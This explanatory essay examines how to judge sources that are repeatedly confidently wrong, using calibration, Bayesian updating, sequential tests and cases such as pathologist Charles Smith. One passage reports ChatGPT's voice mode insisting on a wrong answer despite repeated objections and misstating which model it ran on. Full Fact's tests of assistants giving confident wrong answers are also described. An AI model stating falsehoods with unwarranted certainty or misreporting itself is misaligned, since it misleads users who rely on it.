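# When to stop relying on a person or tool that keeps being confidently wrong

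## What is a pattern of confident error?

Most of what people act on comes from sources they cannot fully check. A source is any person, institution, instrument or program whose claims someone uses without independently verifying them, such as a doctor, a newspaper, a fuel gauge or a chatbot. Every source makes mistakes, but some make them repeatedly while sounding certain, and the people who rely on them have to decide how much to keep doing so. Philosophers have treated this mainly as a problem of trust. Psychologists and computer scientists have more often treated it as a problem of calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right.

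Charles Smith, a pathologist in Ontario, performed autopsies for the province's chief coroner for 20 years and testified in the trials that followed. CTV News' *Criminal cases in which Smith played a key role* lists some of these cases. In one, Smith testified that a four-year-old girl had been assaulted and suffocated. Her uncle, William Mullins-Johnson, spent 12 years in jail for murder before other experts concluded that she had died of natural causes. In another, Smith concluded that a seven-year-old girl had been stabbed 80 times with scissors. Prosecutors charged her mother but withdrew the charge after other pathologists decided that a dog had mauled the girl. In 2005 the chief coroner began reviewing 45 cases that Smith had called homicides or criminally suspicious. According to *From Schadenfreude to Contemplation*, an article on the lessons for forensic experts, the review found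 questionable conclusions of foul play in 20 of them, more than half of which had ended in convictions. The Goudge Inquiry, the public inquiry that followed, described Smith as a "commanding presence who often testified in a dogmatic style".

The second case is much smaller. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described a video in which a content creator known as Husk asked the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The answer is four. ChatGPT said three, spelled the word correctly, said three again, and still said three after Husk had objected about five times. It had also said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode actually ran on an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so here.

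Nobody went to jail because of ChatGPT's mistake about the letter e. The cases also differ as evidence. Smith's errors were separate judgments about separate deaths, whereas ChatGPT mostly repeated a single mistake within one conversation. The video spread because the mistake was funny, so it is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen. We need some definitions to decide whether either case is a pattern.

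### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how sure a source says or implies it is, whether through a number ("90%"), its tone or the absence of words like "perhaps". Accuracy is the share of its claims that are true. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated source is right about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to AI systems, whose confidence scores should equal the probability that the answer is correct.

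A confident error is a false claim stated as certain or nearly certain. A perfectly calibrated adviser who makes ten claims at 90% confidence will make one such error on average. If the claims are independent, there is about a 65% chance of at least one error (39% for exactly one, 19% for two, and 7% for three or more), even though the adviser has done nothing wrong. Three errors in ten should make a listener wonder about the adviser's calibration, and six would be very hard to attribute to bad luck.

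If a source claims to be 100% certain, a single false claim is enough to show that its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In ordinary speech, though, "definitely" rarely means 100%, and the listener has to guess what number the speaker would have given. This causes much of the difficulty in judging confident people, because a source that never states a number can always say afterwards that it had not meant to sound so sure.

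Calibration is also different from accuracy. Someone who gives 50% for heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information about the next toss. An expert who is right 90% of the time but never claims more than 60% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated, because they are underconfident.

A pattern of confident error is a run of false claims, stated as certain or nearly so, that is larger than the source's confidence would lead a listener to expect. The number of claims matters as much as the number of errors. If Smith had held each of his 45 opinions at 90% confidence, four or five mistakes would have been normal. The coroner's review found 20 questionable conclusions, and a dogmatic witness conveys more than 90% confidence. Some of those 20 conclusions may have been correct, but the number of errors would have to be far lower to match the confidence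 he conveyed.

A count of errors is harder to interpret when the source is an AI assistant. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in August that several assistants had repeated online misinformation when asked about it, both before and after Full Fact published its own checks. From mid-July it also put 22 factual questions to five assistants every day for ten weeks. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an account of the results by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that the answers were usually right but lists some plain failures. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Five assistants answering 22 questions a day for 70 days would give about 7,700 answers, and a source that was right 99% of the time would still get about 77 of them wrong.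 A few striking examples therefore cannot establish a pattern by themselves.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that an answer arrived in the same confident tone whether it was correct, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. An unvarying tone might be about right on average, but it doesn't help the listener pick out the bad answers.

### What each combination costs

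A claim can be true or false, and its source can sound confident or unsure. To see how this affects the listener, suppose that checking a claim takes ten minutes, acting on a false one wastes three hours, and the listener checks only when the source sounds unsure.

| | The source sounds confident | The source sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The listener acts at once and loses nothing | The listener spends ten minutes checking a claim that was fine |
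| **The claim is false** | The listener acts on it and loses three hours | The listener spends ten minutes and avoids the three-hour loss |

Under these assumptions, one confident error does as much harm as 18 needless checks. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the same asymmetry: a confidently incorrect answer may lead the user to accept something false, with disastrous results, while a correct answer given without confidence makes the user spend time looking elsewhere. Which is worse depends on the consequences of each. A hesitant but correct source can do more harm than a confidently wrong one if the check is a painful medical test and the mistake would have been trivial.

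They call a single answer calibrated if it was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and miscalibrated otherwise, though strictly only a whole track record can be calibrated. In the condition they call calibrated, the simulated system was right 70% of the time, every answer shown with more than 55% confidence was correct, and every answer shown with less than 45% was wrong. This is poor calibration in the strict sense, since answers shown at 60% confidence should be wrong 40% of the time, but it is excellent for the user because the number almost completely separates right answers from wrong ones. A listener wants stated confidence to match the success rate on average and to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

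The table also leaves out a harm that builds up over time. After enough confident errors, a sensible listener starts checking the confident claims as well, and then even the true ones take ten minutes each. The source's good work loses value because the listener can't tell it from the bad. People do seem to react this way. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which witnesses lost more credibility for an error if they had been confident about it.

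### Relying on a source without trusting it

Reliance is acting on a source's claim, and an observer can measure it, for example by checking whether a patient takes a pill. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or will act well. The two often go together, but the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives an example of how we can "still rely where we no longer trust". After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people who have nowhere else to buy food keep shopping there, with suspicion and anxiety.

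On Baier's account, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on another person's good will. One can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit, or on a stranger's fear of the security guard, without supposing that either person cares about anyone else's welfare. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier wrote that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper on the same question, points out that she distinguished being betrayed from being merely let down, and that most of the literature since has ignored the difference. The distinction is worth keeping because an honest accountant who gets a client's tax wrong has let the client down, but "betrayal" would be too strong a word.

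Katherine Hawley applied the distinction between trust and reliance to distrust. In *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (2016) she contrasts trusting a friend to turn up for coffee with relying on the coffee to keep her awake. Resentment makes sense and an apology is due if the friend doesn't come, whereas if the coffee doesn't work, she can just try another brand. Likewise, she distrusts certain politicians but merely has low expectations of her worn-out car. Elsewhere she proposed that the difference lies in commitment. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

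The commitment account of distrust fits advisers better than the good-will account does, because it explains how someone can distrust a careless expert who wishes everybody well. But it has its own counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports one from Jason D'Cruz, about a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay but does not rely on them to do so, yet it seems odd to say that he distrusts them. Philosophers have not settled what else distrust requires, though they mostly agree that an object such as a kettle cannot betray anyone.

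A tool can therefore deserve heavy reliance without being a fit object of trust in this moral sense. People who say they trust a thermometer mean that they expect it to be right. Paul Faulkner calls that attitude predictive trust, and its failure warrants only disappointment. Assistants are an awkward case because they converse. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which leaves open whether some program might qualify. People can decide whether to act on a program's answers without settling that question. They may also still have reason to blame the people behind the program. Hawley adds that resenting the coffee for being decaf would be a confusion, but resenting the barista who served it by mistake might be reasonable. Landymore similarly criticized companies whose users do not know which model is answering them.

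A client may quietly stop using a bad app, but probably owes a bad longtime adviser a complaint and a chance to answer it. Hawley argues that someone who only estimates the odds that a friend will keep a promise, without being ready to feel grateful or let down, fails to treat the friend as a mature adult.

### Why the source was wrong

A confident error can have at least four kinds of cause. The source may have made an honest error, meaning that it was competent and took reasonable care but the evidence was misleading. It may have been careless, making a claim without the work or knowledge the claim required. It may have been deceitful, stating what it believed to be false or claiming a certainty it knew it lacked. Or it may have had a conflict of interest, where it stood to gain if the listener believed the claim, and this biased its judgment, perhaps without its noticing.

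Sincerity does not excuse carelessness. Hawley describes the ordinary assumption that a trustworthy person can judge her own competence and makes claims only where she is competent. This makes something close to calibration part of trustworthiness, and it explains why people blame speakers for "reckless speculation disguised as sober fact" as well as for lying. A speaker's interests need not conflict with the listener's. Baier's shopkeeper, for example, takes precautions against poisoners to protect his profits, which also makes his customers safer.

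A single pattern of error can also have several causes. The Goudge Inquiry found that Smith had never had the forensic training his work required and that many of his opinions had no sound scientific basis, which is grave carelessness. According to *From Schadenfreude to Contemplation*, the inquiry also concluded that he had misled his superiors, which is deceit. CMAJ's *Judge urges better training and standards for pathologists* (2008) reports that the judge also found that systemic flaws and inattentive superiors had let the errors happen.

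A jury could see none of this, only a confident and apparently well-accredited expert from a world-renowned institution. All four causes lead to false statements made with confidence, and the best evidence of the cause usually comes from the source, whose word is in doubt. A liar has every reason to claim an honest mistake, and a careless person may sincerely believe they made one. Few clients or patients can commission the kind of investigation that Ontario needed to sort out Smith's case. It took a coroner's review and then a public inquiry, which alone lasted 17 months, according to the dates in the Goudge Inquiry's *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report* (2008).

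Occasionally the cause of an error can be identified from the wrong answer. On 4 August Gemini, Google's assistant, said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's checkers worked out that this was the total up to 1 August (14,526) minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the people who had landed on 1 August. The checkers could trace the error because the figures were public. Usually the listener has only the wrong answer and has to decide what to do without knowing the cause.

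### Three decisions

A source's record helps us judge how likely its next claim is to be true. Whether to keep using the source is a separate question, because that also depends on what else is available. Baier's shoppers think worse of the shop but still buy their bread there. A patient might think a doctor is right nine times in ten and still leave for one who is right more often or is easier to check.

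Amends, such as an apology, a refund or a promise to do better, don't show that a person's next claim will be right. When the inquiry into Smith's work opened, his lawyer read a statement saying Smith had made "a number of mistakes for which he is truly sorry". Law Times' *Smith apologizes for mistakes* quotes a lawyer for nine of the people affected, who called this "too little, too late". Even if they had accepted the apology, it would have given them no reason to believe his next autopsy report.

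## How much should each confident error count against a source?

Suppose a delivery firm sends its vans to a mechanic who says he is 95% sure of every diagnosis. The first van comes back and still doesn't run, so the manager learns that his diagnosis was wrong. Even if his stated confidence matches his accuracy, he will be wrong one time in twenty, so she can't conclude much from this error, but she shouldn't ignore it. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much less to trust him.

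### From one error to a probability

In this example, mechanics come in two kinds. When they claim 95% confidence, good mechanics are right 95% of the time and bad ones only 70%. The manager thinks one mechanic in five is bad, based on her experience of the trade.

Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics are bad and 80 are good, and each makes one diagnosis. The bad ones get six wrong (30% of 20) and the good ones get four wrong (5% of 80). Six of the ten mechanics who made an error are bad, so a single error raises the probability that a mechanic is bad from 20% to 60%.

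The calculation is easier to repeat in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the mechanic is bad than if he is good. For an error the ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6. For a correct diagnosis it is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. One error therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is again a probability of 60%. Canceling the error takes about six correct diagnoses.

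After ten diagnoses with k errors, in any order, the odds that the mechanic is bad are 0.25 × 6^k × (0.70/0.95)^(10−k).

| Errors in ten claims | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that he is bad | Chance that his next claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 44% | 84% |
| 3 | 25 | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 207 | 98% | 70% |

Each error in place of a correct diagnosis multiplies the odds that a mechanic is unreliable by about eight. If he makes one error in ten diagnoses, he still looks more reliable than he did at the start, because the nine correct diagnoses outweigh the error. Two errors leave the manager with close to even odds that he is unreliable, and a third is enough, for most purposes, to conclude that he is.

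These results depend on the starting assumptions. If only one mechanic in a hundred is bad, three errors in ten raise the probability to about 20%, not 86%. If half of them are bad, it rises to 96%. The results also depend on how accurate bad mechanics are assumed to be. If they are right half the time, three errors in ten raise the probability from 20% to 74%, because a mechanic that poor would usually have made more than three. Three errors in ten fit an accuracy of 70% best, so no other assumed accuracy for bad mechanics could raise a 20% starting probability above 86%.

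The manager also has to know which diagnoses were right. Listeners often don't know whether a source was right, and judge it partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who claims that the Earth is flat. The claim should make a listener think a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker much less reliable. This is reasonable, but when the listener is wrong, it lowers her trust in a source that is right. The calculations here assume that the manager finds out which diagnoses were right, and the next section covers how to get that feedback.

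### Why an error at 95% counts for more than one at 60%

The logarithmic score measures how badly a source's stated confidence fitted what happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the source gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A mechanic who was 95% sure and wrong gave the truth a probability of 5%, so his penalty is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. If he had been only 60% sure, he would have given the truth 40%, for a penalty of −ln 0.40, or 0.92.

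Higher confidence also reduces the penalty for a correct claim, from 0.51 at 60% confidence to 0.05 at 95%. If the mechanic claims 95% instead of 60%, his penalty is 0.46 lower each time he is right and 2.08 higher each time he is wrong.

A good source is wrong 5% of the time when it claims 95% confidence, so one such error can multiply the odds that the source is bad by at most 1/0.05, or 20, even if the alternative is a source that is always wrong. At 60% confidence, the limit is 1/0.40, or 2.5. The penalties are the natural logarithms of these limits, 3.00 and 0.92. A hesitant source can therefore make more errors than a confident one before it should lose your trust.

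The score also rewards honesty about confidence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a strictly proper rule as one that gives a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports what she believes. The bad mechanic, who says 95% and is right 70% of the time, gets an average penalty of 0.93 per claim. If he said 70%, the penalty would average 0.61, even if he got no better at fixing vans. The difference of 0.32 comes from his overconfidence. It is also the average amount by which each of his claims raises the logarithm of the odds that he is bad, so the more overconfident he is, the faster the manager will find him out.

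Another proper rule is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. The Brier penalty is 0.90 for an error at 95% confidence and 0.36 for one at 60%, a smaller gap than under the logarithmic score. The two rules differ most near certainty, where the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty is 4.61 at 99% confidence and infinite at 100%.

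McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, defends the logarithmic rule because it is the only proper measure that depends solely on the probability given to the true answer. That argument supports the rule for questions with three or more possible answers. For a true-or-false claim, the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score also depends solely on the probability given to the true answer. The better reason to prefer the logarithmic rule here is that it matches Bayes' rule.

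When a source says "definitely" and gives no number, how much an error counts depends heavily on the probability the listener assumes. If she takes the mechanic's "definitely" to mean 95%, an error multiplies the odds that the mechanic is unreliable by 6. If she takes it to mean 99%, a good mechanic would be wrong only once in a hundred times, so the same error multiplies those odds by 30. She should choose the number before she knows how the claims turned out, and use it for all of them.

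### When there is enough evidence to decide

The manager could keep updating forever, but at some point she has to keep the mechanic or drop him. The US Navy faced a similar problem during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how Captain Garret Schuyler asked government statisticians at Columbia University how to compare two designs of projectile. The standard method was to fire a set number of pairs, say 1,000, and judge a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Schuyler thought this wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see much earlier which design was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem without completely solving it, then passed it on to the statistician Abraham Wald.

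Someone who runs the standard test at the 5% level after every firing will eventually reject a true hypothesis, because each look at the data is another chance for a false rejection. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) addresses this with a rule that gives three options after each observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, starting at 1, and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower threshold.

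Suppose the manager wants to dismiss at most 5% of good mechanics and clear at most 5% of bad ones. Wald's upper threshold is then 0.95/0.05, or 19. Any record with a ratio of at least 19 is at least 19 times as probable from a bad mechanic as from a good one. If bad mechanics produce such records 95% of the time, good ones can produce them at most 95%/19, or 5%, of the time. The lower threshold is 1/19 by the same argument.

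If the mechanic's first two diagnoses are both wrong, the ratio reaches 36, which is enough to dismiss him. Any two errors in the first four diagnoses are also enough, as are three in the first ten, which give a ratio of 25. Ten correct diagnoses in a row bring the ratio down to 0.05 and clear him. Two errors in ten usually leave the ratio at 3.1, between the thresholds, so the manager carries on.

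The ratio moves in jumps and tends to overshoot, so the real error rates are lower than the targets. In this example, a good mechanic has about a 3% chance of being dismissed, and a bad one has a 4% to 5% chance of being cleared. QuantEcon also got lower rates in a simulation, 1.2% and 2.2% against targets of 5% and 10%. Testing either kind of mechanic takes ten to fifteen diagnoses on average. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

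The threshold of 19 ignores the prior. Reaching it gives final odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, only for someone who began at even odds. The manager began at 1 to 4, so three errors in ten leave her at 86%, and she would need a ratio of 76 to reach 95%. Someone with good reasons for her prior should use it. Wald's version suits people who must agree on a rule before they agree about the source, such as a hospital and its surgeons. The two 5% rates are also a choice. If keeping a bad mechanic would kill people and dropping a good one would waste an afternoon, the manager should accept more false dismissals.

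### When a source's accuracy could be anything

A real mechanic's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. A common way to handle this is to use the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible accuracy is. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed using it to rate traders in online markets. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve's shape. Each correct claim adds one to a, and each error adds one to b. The expected accuracy, which is also the probability that the next claim will be right, is a/(a + b).

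Someone with no idea how accurate a source is can start at Beta(1,1), which treats every accuracy as equally plausible. After seeing 18 correct claims and no errors, they would be at Beta(19,1), which has an expected accuracy of 19/20, or 95%. If the source then gets three of its next ten claims wrong, they would move to Beta(26,4). The expected accuracy falls to 26/30, or about 87%, so the expected error rate rises from 5% to about 13%.

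That is much milder than the 73% in the table for the same three errors, because the priors differ. The manager gave a 20% chance to an accuracy of 70%, whereas under Beta(19,1) the chance of any accuracy below 80% is only about 1 in 70. She was worried about a known type of bad mechanic, and the errors fitted that worry. Someone who starts from Beta(19,1) has no such worry and treats the errors mostly as bad luck.

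The sum of a and b shows how much experience is behind the starting figure. Beta(190,10) also has an expected accuracy of 95%, but after three errors in ten it falls only to 197/210, or 94%. Starting from Beta(1,1), the same record gives 8/12, or 67%. A firm that has used a mechanic for years should therefore react less to three errors than a new customer would, provided it has kept track of how often he was right. If it has just grown used to him and nobody has checked his reputation, that reputation shouldn't get the weight of 200 observations.

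All these calculations take the count of errors at face value. There are four good reasons not to.

### Errors are noticed more often than successes

Drivers call the manager when a repair fails but rarely mention one that works. Suppose she hears about every wrong diagnosis but only one in five of the correct ones. If a good mechanic gets five of 100 diagnoses wrong, she will hear about all five errors and 19 of the 95 correct diagnoses, so he will seem to be wrong 21% of the time. If she remembers ten of a mechanic's diagnoses and two were wrong, that is about what she should expect from a good mechanic.

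If she knows how lopsided her information is, she can correct for it. A bad mechanic's remembered diagnoses would be wrong 68% of the time, so each remembered error multiplies the odds that he is bad by 3.3 instead of 6, and each remembered success by 0.40 instead of 0.74. With two errors in ten, the probability that he is bad is then about 0.2%, compared with 44% in the table. Usually, though, she won't know the proportions. It is safer to decide in advance which claims to check, such as the next ten or every fifth, and to record all of them. The Ontario coroner's review of Charles Smith's work was somewhat like this, because it selected cases by what he had concluded, not by whether he had been wrong.

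Starting to count after a bad run causes the same problem. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because more patients seemed to be dying than before. Newspapers reported particular concern about a death rate of 80% in the last ten cases. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, reviewed all 371 transplants since 1986. Counting deaths within 30 days, they found that the rate over ten consecutive operations had reached 80% only once, long before the suspension, and was 50% when the programme stopped. Of the seven statistical tests they applied to the full series, three, including Wald's, indicated too many deaths at the end.

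Poloniecki and colleagues concluded that nobody can calculate the rate of false alarms when people decide to test, and choose the test, after seeing poor results. One of them was the hospital's medical director, which gave him an interest in the conclusion, but the statistical point is sound. The hospital may still have been doing badly, since 21% of patients in the whole series died within 30 days, against a benchmark of 15%, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A listener who becomes suspicious after a few striking errors should start a fresh count and judge the source mainly on that.

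### Some questions are harder than others

A mechanic who takes the cars that other garages have given up on will make more errors than one who changes tyres. Surgeons have the same problem, and *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts for it using data from 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. The paper estimates each patient's risk of death before surgery, which ran from 2.5% to 86%. It then scores each outcome by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the outcome would be if the patient's odds of death were doubled, divided by how probable it is at the expected risk. The death of a lowest-risk patient scores 0.67, which roughly doubles the odds that the surgeon is performing at the worse level, while the death of a much sicker patient scores 0.26, which multiplies those odds by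 only 1.3.

The centre's trainees got the straightforward cases, and if an operation went badly wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. So without the adjustment, the trainees looked substantially better than their colleagues, with 2.5% of their patients dying compared with 6.6% overall.

Unlike a surgeon, who can't change how sick a patient is, an adviser who finds a question hard can claim less confidence. A good mechanic who says he is 95% sure is wrong only 5% of the time, even about strange electrical faults. An error at that confidence should therefore count in full, because the difficulty of a question excuses being wrong but not being overconfident. Difficulty matters more when the listener compares two sources that answer different questions, or uses a source's record on easy questions to decide how far to trust its answer to a hard one.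 In those cases she should keep a separate record for each kind of question, or compare the sources on the same questions.

She should also have someone other than the source rate each question's difficulty before the answer is known. Steiner and colleagues warned that surgeons could inflate the subjective parts of a risk score, knowingly or not, until they always seemed to do better than predicted. An adviser who says after each error that the question was unusually hard is doing the same thing.

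### Several errors can have one cause

Multiplying by 6 for each error assumes that the errors are independent once we know whether the mechanic is good or bad. If he misdiagnosed three vans because his scanner was faulty that morning, the second and third errors add almost no evidence to the first. If we count the three as one, he has one error and seven successes, and the probability that he is bad is 15% instead of 86%. Jøsang and Ismail make the same assumption when they combine ratings from different people, which rules out counting the same rating twice.

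The ChatGPT conversation about the letter e in "seventeen" is an extreme case. A listener who counted each repetition of the mistake as a new error would quickly become almost certain that the assistant was bad at everything. But the repetitions do show that the assistant didn't correct itself when challenged, and that failure deserves to be counted separately.

The remedy is to group errors by cause and count each cause once. Successes need the same treatment, since ten correct answers copied from one good almanac are closer to one observation than to ten. But errors that share a cause should still count separately if the cause is the source's own incompetence. Smith's lack of forensic training, for example, may explain many of his wrong conclusions, but incompetence is what the hypothesis "this source is bad" describes. The faulty scanner's errors count once because a good mechanic could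 have had the same scanner, and replacing it would solve the problem. Until someone replaces it, the manager should expect more errors, however good the mechanic is.

### The source may have changed

A source's accuracy can change, although we have treated it as fixed so far. People get tired, garages hire new staff, and companies replace the models behind their assistants. A long record can then make the source look better or worse than it now is.

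One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, start from Beta(1,1) and consider a source with five successes followed by a failure. The ordinary Beta model gives a 75% chance that the next outcome will be a success. Halving the weight of all earlier evidence with each new outcome lowers that to just under 50%, which is an overreaction unless the source has really changed.

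Forgetting old evidence also limits how much a listener can learn. If she multiplies the old weights by 0.9 at each step, her whole record can never weigh more than ten fresh observations, even after thousands of claims. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that the literature gave little guidance on how fast to forget. She can do better by starting a new record from the date the source changed and using the old one as a weak prior, but only if someone tells her that date. Users of an assistant often don't know which model is answering them.

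When the date of a change is unknown, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, works better than Wald's test, which ends once it reaches a verdict. Steiner and colleagues used a version of CUSUM for their surgeons. The manager adds 1.79 (the logarithm of 6) for each error and subtracts 0.31 for each correct diagnosis, but never lets the total fall below zero, so the mechanic can't build up credit. If he gets 100 diagnoses right and then two wrong, the ordinary update still puts the odds that he is bad at about one in two trillion, because it assumes he has been the same mechanic throughout. The CUSUM total rises from zero to 3.58, which is past 2.94, the logarithm of Wald's threshold of 19.

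With the limit at 2.94, however, a good mechanic would set off a false alarm about once in 150 diagnoses, because the chart runs indefinitely and a chance run of errors will eventually cross the limit. Steiner and colleagues set their limit at 4.5 for a rise in deaths, which meant a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at that centre. A higher limit also takes longer to reveal a real decline. Even a genuine alarm shows only that there have been more errors than expected, and Steiner and colleagues recommended that an independent assessor examine the individual deaths to find out why.

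## How can you tell that a source was wrong, and what does that say about its other claims?

The delivery firm's manager couldn't diagnose a van herself, but she could see whether it ran after the repair. Most listeners have no such check. Someone who looks up a date in an encyclopedia, for example, will probably never learn whether the entry was right. People consult sources about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors, and they have no reason to check a plausible one.

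In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) took up the question for a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

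### What a layperson can use

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of the premises belong to the experts' own field and she can't tell whether they are true or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, the novice may take that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Charles Smith's commanding manner before Ontario juries, for example, was not evidence of how the children had died.

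Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is right about true-or-false questions 80% of the time. She is four times as likely to call a claim true if it is true as if it is false, so her endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If an equally good expert who worked separately agrees, the two together multiply the odds by 16. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one says, the figure stays at 4, and adding a thousand more people who do the same doesn't change it. It also stays at 4 if the second expert repeats her only 40% of the time, provided he is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right.

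Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists are somewhat independent of each other, since they have reason to criticize each other. He is more doubtful about going with the majority when experts are fairly evenly divided, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since examiners award a degree when a candidate has mastered what they themselves accept. If a whole field shares a mistake, it will award degrees to people who make the same mistake. Credentials can also be genuine but irrelevant, as Smith's were.

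An outsider can more easily find out about a source's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a good reason to prefer the nonprofit report when two reports conflict and there is no other reason to trust one over the other. The gap doesn't show that any particular company report was wrong, and part of it could arise if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

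Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answers can still judge some of the old ones, because a question that is beyond laypeople at one time can be easy for them later. In 2001, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. A layperson who can't fix an air conditioner can also see that it works again after the repair. One success might be luck, but luck is a poor explanation when an expert repeatedly finds the right answer among thousands of possible ones.

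If a layperson has verified that an expert has a good record, she can also have reason to trust people whose records she hasn't seen. The people the expert trained probably share some of the expert's skill, and the expert's opinion of others in the field is worth having. But a juror can't collect the witnesses' records himself, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

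A source's interests, its credentials and the views of other experts help a person decide whom to ask, and a good rebuttal may alert her to a mistake. But to count the errors of a source she already relies on, she needs to find out what was true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a paper presenting a computer model, gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability one can eventually assess by comparing its results with what happened. When people can't learn the outcome, they tend to rely on what they already believe.

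### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

As the flat-Earth example showed, it can be reasonable to trust a source less because it said something improbable. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) examines two mathematical accounts of how this should work. The simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind she has, so each report changes both her belief in the claim and her trust in the source.

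Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is reliable, which is odds of 4 to 1. The source then makes a claim that she considers only 10% likely to be true. A reliable source would have a 10% chance of making this claim, because it would do so only if the claim were true. An unreliable source would make it half the time, whether or not it was true. Hearing the claim therefore multiplies her odds by 0.10/0.50, or one fifth, and her trust in the source falls from 80% to 44%. Her belief in the claim rises from 10% to 50%. If she had considered the claim 90% likely, hearing it would have raised her trust to 88%.

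Now suppose the source makes three such claims on unrelated subjects, all of them true. The listener was 90% sure of the opposite each time, so after each claim she cuts her odds that the source is reliable by a factor of five. Her trust in it falls from 80% to 44%, then to 14%, then to 3%. The first claim raised her confidence that it was true from 10% to 50%. By the third, she nearly ignores the source even though it has been right every time, and her confidence in the claim rises only from 10% to 13%.

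She has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. If the things she is 90% sure of are true nine times in ten, a source that contradicts her is usually wrong, and the method works. It fails when she is overconfident, and she is most likely to need a source on subjects where her own beliefs are poor. She also can't tell when it has failed, because a source that is wrong and a source that corrects her both contradict what she believes.

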